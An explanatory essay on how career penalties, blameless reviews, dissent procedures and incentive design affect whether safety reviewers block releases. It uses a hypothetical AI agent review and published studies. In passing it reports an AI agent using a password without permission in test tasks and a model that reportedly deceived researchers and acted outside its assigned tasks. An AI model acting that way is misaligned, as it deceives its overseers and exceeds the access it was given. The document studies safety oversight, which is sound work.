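# Blameless escalation and protected dissent in safety reviews

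## What a safety review decides and what blocking can cost the reviewer

A safety review examines whether a product's risk is acceptable before the product is released. Makers of aircraft, medicines, reactors and, more recently, AI systems hold such reviews, and at least one participant can usually block the release. Blocking delays a launch that many colleagues have worked for, and the person who does it may later lose promotions, assignments or standing. To protect reviewers from these losses, organisations have developed practices such as blameless incident reviews and formal procedures for dissent. These practices are popular, but it is much less clear how far they change the number of releases that reviewers block, and whether reviewers then block the right ones.

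Suppose a company plans a Thursday release of an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own. On the Monday before, four people meet to review it. The product manager has promised the date to customers. An engineer reports that in the last safety test, the agent used a password without permission in 3 of 200 trial tasks. The product team blamed unclear instructions, rewrote them, ran the 200 tasks again and got 1 case. Chance alone could easily produce a drop from 3 to 1, so the second run is weak evidence that the new instructions helped. The safety reviewer would like two more weeks of testing. The vice-president who runs the meeting wants a go or no-go decision now.

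Real reviews do sometimes block a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, which is much less ambiguous evidence than 3 cases in 200.

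Safety reviews can take place under pressure to launch. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), employees at both companies said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Mills's sources are unnamed and Robinson had already left, so none of this establishes how any particular review went. It does suggest that a reviewer at such a company may expect executives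 to favor launching.

### Advice, a signature and a veto

The product team builds the product and wants to ship it. The reviewer judges the risk, and the decision maker, usually an executive, weighs that risk against the launch date. A board of directors or a government regulator may oversee all of them, but it may hear of a dispute only if someone escalates it.

The effect of a reviewer's "no" depends on the reviewer's authority. At its weakest, the "no" is only advice, and the decision maker is free to go ahead. Amazon's written process for its most capable AI models works roughly this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety policies, quotes the process. The testing team reports any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leadership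 then makes the go/no-go decision. One of the three recipients therefore heads the unit that built the model. The comparison gives Amazon 10 percent on whether it designates people to advise and challenge management.

A required signature is stronger because the release cannot proceed without it. A reviewer can block the release by withholding the signature, without having to persuade anybody. A superior can often sign instead or waive the requirement, but doing so puts the superior's name on the decision, which may make them hesitate.

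A veto means that nobody can go ahead until its holder agrees. Outside regulators hold the firmest vetoes. A company cannot lawfully market a new medicine without the drug regulator's approval, even if its chief executive wants to. A veto inside a company is often weaker than it looks, because the executives who granted it can take it back or move its holder to other work.

Job titles don't show these differences. "Safety sign-off" may mean an email that the vice-president can ignore, or a form required before the software can ship. In the Monday meeting, an adviser gets the two weeks only if the vice-president agrees, while a required signatory gets them unless overruled by the vice-president. For AI systems, outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the rules for deciding whether and on what conditions a system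 goes into use have become more visible for public releases, but that far less is public about models that a company makes available only to its own staff. Some researchers suspect that governance of those internal decisions is largely absent.

### Two errors, one of them easier to see

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or blocking a safe one. When a product is delayed, everyone soon knows that it missed its release date, and the sales department can calculate how much money the delay cost.

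Harm tends to take longer to appear. Suppose a fault injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 500 users has about a 5 percent chance of turning up at least one case. If the product then reaches a million people, the fault injures about 100 of them, perhaps over many months and in different places. Each injury may have another plausible explanation, so nobody may ever connect them.

A correct block is even harder to recognise, because the harm it prevented does not happen. A week later, the only visible result is a missed deadline, whether the product was dangerous or harmless.

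This imbalance is not universal. An official who approves a medicine that kills people may face a public inquiry, whereas patients who are dying because a good medicine was delayed seldom know that the delay is the cause. The official may therefore be under pressure to block too much. The direction of the pressure depends on who sees each kind of error and who is blamed for it, and economists have built formal models of this.

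### What the reviewer stands to lose

A reviewer may expect a block to damage their own career. Fear of such damage is common well beyond safety work. In its account of a study covering 33 countries, BI Norwegian Business School (2021) lists it as one of four broad reasons why employees stay silent.

Dismissal is only a small part of what people fear when they consider raising a concern. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and 34 of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Thirty percent of the sample feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5 percent feared damage to relationships they needed for their work, and 22.5 percent mentioned retaliation or punishment, such as losing the job or a promotion.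 Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin also sketch how a label can harm a career. Colleagues trust the person less, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating, so the person's work suffers, which then seems to justify the label. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university, so the percentages are weak evidence about workplaces in general. The mechanism is more useful because it describes how speaking up can harm someone's career without any manager deciding to punish them.

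A much larger survey gives a similar picture of what happens to people who do speak. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) drew on answers from more than 40,000 federal employees in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source, about a third perceived reprisals or threats. Roughly 400 respondents described what form these took:

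| Form of reprisal | Share who said they experienced it |
|---|---|
| Shunning by coworkers or managers | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 45.9% |
| Denial of promotion | 38.9% |
| Dismissal | 8.9% |

These are perceptions, and most of the wrongdoing was waste, not danger. A safety reviewer is also in a different position from an employee who stumbles on fraud. Objecting is part of the reviewer's job, so it should do the reviewer less harm. But people know from the start who objected, and the reviewer will face the same product team again next quarter.

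Evidence from AI companies is thinner and comes largely from campaigners. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies*, which asks firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI resource* describes six named people who raised concerns at technology companies, including Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after a dispute over AI ethics research. All six tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. Six public cases are too few to estimate a rate, and such a collection would miss anyone who objected, lost a good assignment and said no more about it.

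### Four practices and when they act

Formal dissent is a recorded objection that the organisation's rules oblige someone to answer. It usually follows an escalation path, a defined route to people senior to the decision-makers. It can come before or after the decision, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a procedure for each case. The NRC describes a "non-concurrence" as an objection to a draft that staff are still reviewing, and a "differing professional opinion" as an objection to an established agency position.

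Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt an activity immediately, without permission, when it seems unsafe. It applies after the work has been approved and started. For example, a crane operator can stop a lift, or an engineer can freeze a software update that has reached 5 percent of users, and people can debate afterwards whether that was right.

A blameless incident review follows a failure. Investigators look for causes in the system, such as a confusing display or a missing test, and do not punish honest error, on the theory that staff who expect punishment will hide what they know. A related policy, just culture, also excuses honest error but allows punishment for reckless conduct. Either can affect the next release decision only indirectly, through what people learned from the last failure and how they saw the organisation treat those involved.

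Protection from retaliation forbids harming a person's job or prospects because they raised a concern. An employee usually can't contest retaliation, such as a demotion, until they have suffered it or face it, so the protection can affect a review only if the reviewer is confident beforehand that it will hold. AI companies differ widely in their support for such protection. Some have embraced legal protections such as California's SB 53 and published their whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, while one company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among its employees.

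### Fear and futility

People keep quiet because they fear that speaking up will hurt them or because they think it is futile, and a remedy for one may not address the other. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal study of the NRC's dissent procedures, says that a sound objection improves a decision only if the person who holds it chooses to raise it and the process then ends in an appropriate decision. Some staff hold back because they do not trust the outcome, others because they expect consequences for themselves.

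It is hard to say whether fear or a sense of futility matters more. In the federal survey, 54 percent of respondents said that a belief that nothing would be done would weigh on their decision to report wrongdoing, while 37 percent said the same of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. But the questionnaire split fear into about ten separate worries, including coworkers' reactions, appraisals and promotion, so the share of staff held back by at least one of them may be well above 37 percent, and possibly above 54. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, a quarter of the interviewees mentioned futility, slightly fewer than the share who mentioned being labeled or damaging relationships.

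The most common worry in the survey, shared by 74 percent, was having sufficient proof. The reviewer in the Monday meeting has the same problem, with 3 cases in 200 and then 1. Promises to protect reviewers and listen to them don't resolve it. A rule that reasonable suspicion is enough to pause a release might. The Board similarly advised agencies to investigate reasonable suspicions without demanding absolute proof.

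The obvious remedies for fear are anonymity, where practical, and a credible ban on retaliation. The remedies for futility are a duty to answer objections, a route past the manager who dismissed them, and some visible sign that objections occasionally succeed. Stop-work authority addresses futility directly, because the work does stop, but it exposes the worker who uses it. Some rules try to address both problems. The version of the NRC's directive on differing professional opinions approved in NRC (1999), which was later revised, promises an independent and impartial review and protection from retaliation "in any form". Informal conduct may matter as much as rules. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys summarised by NYU Stern, employees who felt powerless tended to withhold concerns, but much less so when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

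### Why a count of blocks misleads

The number of products blocked depends on both the reviewers' willingness to object and the quality of the products they receive. Comparing that number before and after one of these practices is introduced would be the easiest way to judge the practice, but it wouldn't separate the two factors. As a simplified, invented example, suppose a company's reviewers examine 100 products a year and never block a sound one.

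| Situation | Flawed products reaching review | Share of these blocked | Blocks | Flawed products released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewers feel safer | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Products get worse | 16 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Teams fix problems earlier | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewers grow afraid | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

The number of blocks does not show how many flawed products were released. Whether reviewers block eight products or two, the number of flawed releases could be two or eight. In practice, reviewers also block some sound products, which makes the count even harder to interpret. The NRC's own study also rejects the number of formal dissents as a measure of effectiveness, and Harrison adds that nobody can measure how often staff settle a disagreement in ordinary discussion before it becomes a filing.

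A good study would therefore count blocks, reviews held and, as far as possible, the changes product teams made before review. It would also record overrides, because blocks don't protect anyone if executives routinely override them. It would track harm for years after release, comparing products released without objection with those released despite one. If the contested products turned out no more harmful, the reviewers may have been objecting to the wrong things, or the executives may have been good at judging which objections to override. No study could show whether unreleased products would have caused harm.

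The study would also have to track the reviewers who blocked products. It could compare their promotions, assignments and departures over the next several years with those of colleagues of the same rank who approved similar products, which would give some idea of how blocking affects a reviewer's career. The comparison could still understate the harm if only reviewers with secure positions dare to block.

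## Theory: when a reviewer gains or loses by blocking

A small model helps show when a career penalty distorts a reviewer's decision and which remedies might correct it. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

### Two thresholds

Let D be the cost of a delay to the organisation, L the loss if a harmful product goes out, and p the probability that this product is harmful. Releasing it costs the organisation pL on average. Blocking costs D, assuming that the delay is long enough to find and fix the fault. The organisation should therefore block when pL is greater than D, which means when

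p > D/L.

If D is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2 percent.

The reviewer has different things to lose. Blocking brings a career cost c, whether or not the block was right. Approving costs the reviewer nothing unless the product does harm and someone traces the harm back to the approval. Call the probability of that tracing a, and the damage that the blame does to the reviewer b. A reviewer who thinks only about their own career compares c with pab, and blocks when

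p > c/(ab).

With c = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 10, the reviewer's threshold is 20 percent. Suppose the reviewer in the Monday meeting puts the chance of harm at 5 percent. The company would lose 2.5 on average by releasing and 1 by waiting, so it should wait. But the reviewer expects to lose 0.25 by approving and 1 by blocking, so the reviewer approves. The same happens with every product whose risk is between 2 and 20 percent.

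Cutting c to 0.1 lowers the reviewer's threshold to 2 percent. The reviewer is as selfish as before, but now blocks the same products the company would want blocked.

Suppose the company instead leaves c at 1 and promises not to punish honest mistakes, so that b falls from 10 to 2. Then ab equals 1, and the reviewer never blocks, because the probability of harm would have to exceed 100 percent. Reducing the blame for bad approvals without reducing what the reviewer loses by blocking can therefore weaken a safety review. Even cutting both c and b tenfold, to c = 0.1 and b = 1, would leave the threshold at 20 percent.

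A company could easily make this mistake. An executive can remove blame by announcing that nobody will be punished after an incident, but it is much harder to stop a product team from resenting the person who delayed its launch.

### Reviewers who care about harm

Most reviewers presumably care about more than their careers. Suppose a reviewer also counts a tenth of the company's losses from delay and harm as their own. The reviewer then blocks when p exceeds (c + 0.1D)/(ab + 0.1L). The table compares this reviewer with one who cares only about their career, with a, D and L as before.

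| Career cost c | Blame b | Threshold if the reviewer thinks only of their career | Threshold if the reviewer also feels a tenth of the company's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | never blocks | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | never blocks | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | indifferent | 2% |

Removing blame still makes the second reviewer more reluctant to block, but the effect is much smaller. If the reviewer also loses nothing by blocking, only the company's costs matter to them, and their threshold for blocking is exactly the company's. This is the most favorable case for blamelessness, and it depends on removing both blame and the reviewer's personal loss from blocking.

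Caring about the outcome doesn't always prevent bias, though. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who want to make good decisions and also want to look competent. They regulate an electricity company that knows its own costs. The company publicises the mistake if they are wrongly tough on its prices, but keeps quiet if they are wrongly generous. Able officials still try to decide correctly, since publicity shows off their judgment. Less able ones are generous too often, because nobody exposes that error. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005), a short essay on public agencies, makes the same point about complaints in general, noting that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to report it. Similarly, a product team will protest against a block it considers mistaken, but is unlikely to complain about an approval it should not have received.

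Leaver tested the idea on US state utility commissions, reasoning that commissioners with longer terms would worry less about their reputations. Where utilities' operating expenses were lowest, and a price review could therefore cut bills, reviews were about 12 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms. Where expenses were highest, term length made no difference. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for an average household. Electricity pricing is very different from product safety, but the result is some evidence that secure jobs make officials more willing to be tough.

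Another reply to the model is that blamelessness may improve the reviewer's estimate of p, because people who do not fear punishment say more about what went wrong last time. Suppose the reviewer with some concern for harm sees 100 products and knows only that about 5 of them will do harm. The estimated risk for each is 5 percent, below the 11 percent threshold, so the reviewer approves them all. The company then stops blaming anyone for bad approvals, which raises the threshold to 22 percent. Engineers now talk freely about earlier failures, and the reviewer learns that 10 of the products contain a component that has failed before. Those 10 carry a 32 percent risk each, which is above the new threshold, and the other 90 carry 2 percent.

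The reviewer blocks the 10, and the expected number of harmful releases falls from 5 to 1.8, even though the reviewer now demands stronger evidence before blocking. But if the 10 products had carried a 15 percent risk, the reviewer would have approved them, while the same information would have led to a block under the old threshold. So whether blameless reviews help depends partly on how much people disclose, which cannot be determined from theory.

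### Objections that change nothing

So far we have assumed that an objection always stops the release. Now let q be the chance that it does, and suppose that a reviewer overruled by an executive still shares the blame if the product does harm. Objecting then saves the reviewer from blame only with probability q, so the threshold becomes c/(qab).

Protection from retaliation cut c to 0.1 and the threshold to 2 percent. If executives override nine objections in ten, q is 0.1 and the threshold goes back to 20 percent. If q is 0.02, the reviewer never objects.

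The reviewer is better off if a written objection clears them of blame. They then have a reason to object even when the objection won't work, because the record will protect them later. But if q is 0.02, 100 such objections stop only two releases, so the company collects many warnings and ships almost the same products.

Protection lowers c but does not change q, so executives also have to raise q. They should not aim for a q of 1, because a mistaken reviewer could then stop a release as easily as a correct one.

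### Yes-men

The model takes c as given, but economists have also asked why disagreement is costly. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives one answer that does not require a boss who dislikes dissent. It starts from a firm that wants its workers to put in effort but can evaluate them only by a supervisor's subjective judgment.

*Why Yes Men*, a blog post on Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who has a rough estimate of some quantity and an employee who can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages effort, because careful work tends to bring the employee's estimate closer to the truth and therefore closer to the boss's, but it also gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

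Suppose the vice-president believes the AI agent has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, while the reviewer's tests point to 5 percent. A reviewer who reports 3 percent will look more competent to the vice-president than one who reports 5. Nobody has threatened the reviewer, and the vice-president may sincerely think the higher figure reflects poor work. A ban on retaliation would do little to protect the reviewer, because a poor appraisal given in good faith is hard to recognise as retaliation.

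Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagree that a firm must choose between effort and honesty, and show that an optimally designed contract can secure both. A company may not be able to run ordinary appraisals and promotions with that precision. Competition for promotion may add to the problem. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that employees competing for rank can become yes-men whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions.

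The theory fits some workplaces badly. As Overcoming Bias points out, a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the employee has finished working, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. The blog suggests that managers make agreement easy because they would look incompetent to their own bosses if all their subordinates disagreed with them. If that is right, advice to speak last will appeal least to the managers who most need it. Trying it still takes little effort, since the vice-president could collect written risk estimates on Monday before saying anything.

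### Copying the first reviewer

Colleagues can influence a reviewer as much as a boss can. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore their own information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, set out the model in full. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private signal about whether the investment is good. Able managers get informative signals and the others get noise, but managers don't know whether they are able. Observers later judge each manager's ability from the decision and the result.

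A version for safety reviews, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Half of all reviewers are able and read the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time. The other half are right 50 percent of the time, so an average reviewer is right 65 percent of the time. Before the review, everyone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the product is safe. The first reviewer reads the evidence as reassuring and approves, which raises the figure to 74 percent. The second reads it as worrying. The two readings cancel out, so the second reviewer's private estimate returns to 60 percent.

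Observers will think better of a reviewer who turns out to be right. The second reviewer has worrying evidence, but "safe" is still the more likely answer, so he or she approves and nobody else learns about the evidence. Suppose harm would cost the company three times as much as a delay, so it should block the release if the risk of harm is above one third. The company believes the risk is 26 percent and releases the product. If it had known about the second reviewer's evidence, it would have put the risk at 40 percent and blocked the release.

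Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other for the sake of their reputations only if able managers tend to make similar errors. Under that assumption, contradicting a colleague suggests that one of the two is incompetent, and being wrong together looks more forgivable. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture notes *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the assumption is necessary only in a special case. In the example above, the two reviewers' errors are independent, and the second reviewer still copies the first. Copying is therefore likely under a wider range of conditions than Scharfstein and Stein suggested.

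The model assumes that observers eventually learn whether an investment was good even if nobody made it. This is doubtful for safety reviews, because people seldom find out whether a blocked product would have been unsafe. A lone objector therefore has less hope of being proved right than a lone manager in the model, which probably makes copying others more attractive.

Reviewers who care only about the result may also copy, because several earlier decisions can outweigh one person's own evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding, and it means that agreement among reviewers doesn't prove they are worried about their reputations. Protecting reviewers who copy for this reason from retaliation would not affect their copying, but showing them the evidence behind the earlier decisions would. Asking all reviewers to write down a verdict before they hear anyone else's would deal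 with both kinds of copying. Choosing established reviewers might also help. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with high reputations copy less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome damages them less.

### Two reviewers and two rules

How an organisation combines reviewers' decisions matters even if every reviewer is honest. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare two ways to arrange approvals by two evaluators: a hierarchy, where both must approve a project, and a polyarchy, where approval from either is enough. If each evaluator approves a given project with probability r, the hierarchy approves it with probability r² and the polyarchy with probability r(2 − r). The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

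In a safety review, a hierarchy lets either reviewer block a release, while a polyarchy requires both to agree to block. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 percent of bad releases and wrongly stops 10 percent of good ones. In a hierarchy, both reviewers miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of bad releases, so the pair catches 91 percent. Both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of good releases, so the pair wrongly stops 19 percent. In a polyarchy, the pair catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of bad releases and wrongly stops 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of good ones.

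All of this assumes, as Sah and Stiglitz do, that the reviewers err independently. Two reviewers who read the same test report or trained under the same manager may miss the same things. The next table shows the effect of increasingly correlated errors. At a correlation of 1, the reviewers always reach the same verdict.

| Rule | Correlation | Bad releases caught | Good releases wrongly stopped |
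|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 70% | 10% |
| Either can block | 0 | 91% | 19% |
| Either can block | 0.5 | 80.5% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree | 0 | 49% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 59.5% | 5.5% |
| Either rule | 1 | 70% | 10% |

With perfect correlation, the second reviewer adds nothing under either rule. The same is true of a second reviewer who always copies the first, so a company may pay for a second review and gain nothing from it.

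Sah and Stiglitz give a way to choose between letting either reviewer block a release and requiring both to agree to block it. The choice matters only when the reviewers disagree, so the company should ask how likely a disputed release is to be bad. If the reviewers are independent, they disagree on 42 percent of bad releases and 18 percent of good ones. If 10 percent of all proposed releases are bad, about 21 percent of the disputed ones are. A company that blocks any release with more than a 2 percent chance of being bad should therefore let either reviewer block. Requiring agreement would be better only if fewer than about 0.9 percent of proposed releases were bad.

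With more reviewers, other rules are possible. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) shows that when a committee of fixed size requires more members to agree before approval, it approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. A majority rule can still make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. If it takes two of three independent reviewers to block a release, and each is as accurate as before, they catch 78 percent of bad releases and wrongly stop about 3 percent of good ones. But this rule misses more than twice as many bad releases as one that lets either of two reviewers block.

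People may also behave differently when they know that someone else will check. Sah and Stiglitz find that evaluators should approve more readily when a project needs two approvals than when it needs only one. This adjustment is sensible, but it reduces the benefit of a second check. If each reviewer's catch rate fell from 70 to 45 percent, the two together would catch about 70 percent of problems, no more than one careful reviewer.

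Their main analysis leaves out rewards and punishments. Adding them could make matters worse, because it is harder to blame any one person for a joint decision. If a second signature halves a, the chance that the reviewer is blamed for harm, the threshold in the original example rises from 20 to 40 percent.

### Reviewers who block too much

A reviewer who faces a small penalty for blocking and a large one for approving something harmful will make the opposite mistake. In the original model, with b still at 10, a career penalty of 0.02 for blocking gives a threshold of 0.4 percent. The reviewer would then impose a delay with a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of as little as 0.2. With no career penalty for blocking, a reviewer who thinks only of their career would block any product that carried any risk. Completely protecting people who block while severely blaming people who approve therefore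 leads to too many blocks.

Critics say the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has an incentive to delay approvals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that holding back a good drug is an error that does not inherently correct itself.

That argument, like the low visibility of the patients harmed by delay, explains why an agency might be too cautious, but doesn't show whether it is. Showing that requires comparing the harm from approving ineffective drugs with the harm from rejecting effective ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this for 25 of the most lethal diseases in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*. The conventional standard for clinical trials allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. They calculated the chance that would minimise the expected harm to patients, given the severity of each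 disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no effective treatment, it was 27.9 percent, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, so the usual standard was too lax. A company that reviews both a spelling tool and an autonomous agent under the same rule should likewise expect it to block too much in one case and too little in the other.

Evidence from policing suggests that one-sided accountability can change behavior a great deal. Prendergast (2021), in *"Drive and Wave"*, studied the Los Angeles police after a corruption scandal. From 1998, the department investigated every complaint against an officer. By 2002 arrests per crime had fallen by 40 percent, as officers avoided encounters that might lead to complaints. Late that year the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate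 had returned to its earlier level. The arrest rate of the county sheriff's department, which polices neighboring areas, barely changed over the same period.

Prendergast attributes much of the response to the fact that suspects could easily get an officer investigated, while victims had little power over an officer who did nothing. In Prendergast's model, more scrutiny from suspects can reduce excessive force without discouraging police work only if victims also have enough influence. The stricter system may have had benefits, since use of force per crime rose by 35 percent after the department relaxed it. An arrest is very different from a product review, but the study supports holding people accountable for failing to act as well as for acting wrongly.

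For a safety reviewer, this would mean replacing the general career penalty for blocking with a small penalty for unnecessary blocks, perhaps no more than mild criticism. If the expected blame for approving a harmful product is 5, as in the original example, an expected penalty of about 0.1 for blocking a harmless one gives the right threshold of 2 percent.

It can be hard to tell which blocks were unnecessary, but further testing can help. If the two extra weeks that the reviewer wanted on Monday allowed 2,000 more trials, about 30 cases of unauthorised password use would suggest that the new instructions had done nothing, while about 10 would suggest that they had helped. But it would be unfair to judge each block by how the product turned out. If the threshold is 2 percent, a reviewer is right to block products with a 5 percent risk of harm, even though 19 out of 20 of them would have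 done no harm. A rule that penalised blocking harmless products would punish the reviewer for nearly all of these correct decisions. The company would do better to record the reviewer's estimate and reasons at the time, and judge those over many reviews.

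## Experiments: changing reviewers' incentives and protecting those who report

Researchers tried judging reviewers by their accuracy over many cases in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They paid pollution auditors partly for the accuracy of their readings and stopped polluters from choosing their own auditors. The results are some of the clearest evidence that changing reviewers' incentives changes what they report.

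### Auditors whom the polluters do not choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a client. The regulator can strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm may check the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

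*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new auditing system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

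The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

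The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, which suggests that the drop wasn't only due to better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting remained, as 39 percent of particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of re-checks.

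Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They attribute the dirtiest plants' larger reductions to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. A product team would probably respond the same way, fixing the problems an honest reviewer reports only if someone is likely to act on the report.

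The trial tested the new system as a single package, so it can't show how much accuracy pay or random assignment would achieve alone, and some parts might achieve very little. Re-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still hire lenient auditors, and without re-checks, auditors could take the extra money without reporting more accurately. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. However, the researchers did not randomise accuracy pay separately, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

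An outside auditor who reports bad news risks losing one client among several, but a safety reviewer usually depends on the company whose product is under review for salary and promotion. For example, some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Random assignment would help these reviewers less if the vice-president who wants the launch also influences their careers. A company could still copy part of the system by having someone outside the product division assign reviewers and appraise their work.

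Pollution readings are also easier to check than safety judgments. After the Monday meeting, a second team could rerun the 200 tasks to check the engineer's count of password violations, but it could not check the reviewer's estimate of a 5 percent chance of harm in the same way. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence for re-checking test results at random, but much weaker evidence for paying reviewers for accurate judgments.

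### Bonuses that change the risk estimate

Bank loan officers resemble safety reviewers more closely, because they are employees who estimate risk and then approve or reject. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked experienced loan officers in India to evaluate real past loan applications. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, and varied how they paid the officers. One scheme rewarded every approval. Another rewarded officers for approving loans that were repaid and penalised them for approving loans that went bad.

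Loan officers whose pay depended on repayment examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Delaying the payment weakened this effect. More generous pay for approvals also led officers to rate the same loans as less risky.

The threshold model treats the reviewer's estimate of the risk as fixed, but the loan officers' estimates changed with how they were paid. A reviewer with a launch bonus might honestly put the AI agent's chance of harm at 2 percent where a reviewer without one would say 5 percent. Asking for a written estimate would not remove that bias.

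The scheme that made loan officers more careful would be harder to copy. Banks make many similar loans and eventually learn which ones went bad. A safety reviewer may see 20 very different products in a year, and harm from any of them may take years to appear, so a bonus or penalty that depends on it may have little influence. With so few cases, such a scheme would also reward luck. The experiment didn't include colleagues who resent a rejection, so it doesn't show how reviewers would respond to a hostile product team. Its findings about pay do give companies a good reason not to reward reviewers, or their managers, for launching on time.

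### Hiding an objection among random ones

Better pay does little to reassure a reviewer who has noticed a problem but fears what will happen if colleagues learn who raised it. A company can promise confidentiality, but the reviewer may not believe it, and records can leak. Some survey methods are designed to protect people even if their answers leak.

The oldest of these methods, randomised response, dates from 1965. Suppose a company asks each reviewer whether a release should wait. The reviewer secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 or a 2, and answers truthfully on any other number. If a "yes" leaks, the reviewer can say the die determined the answer.

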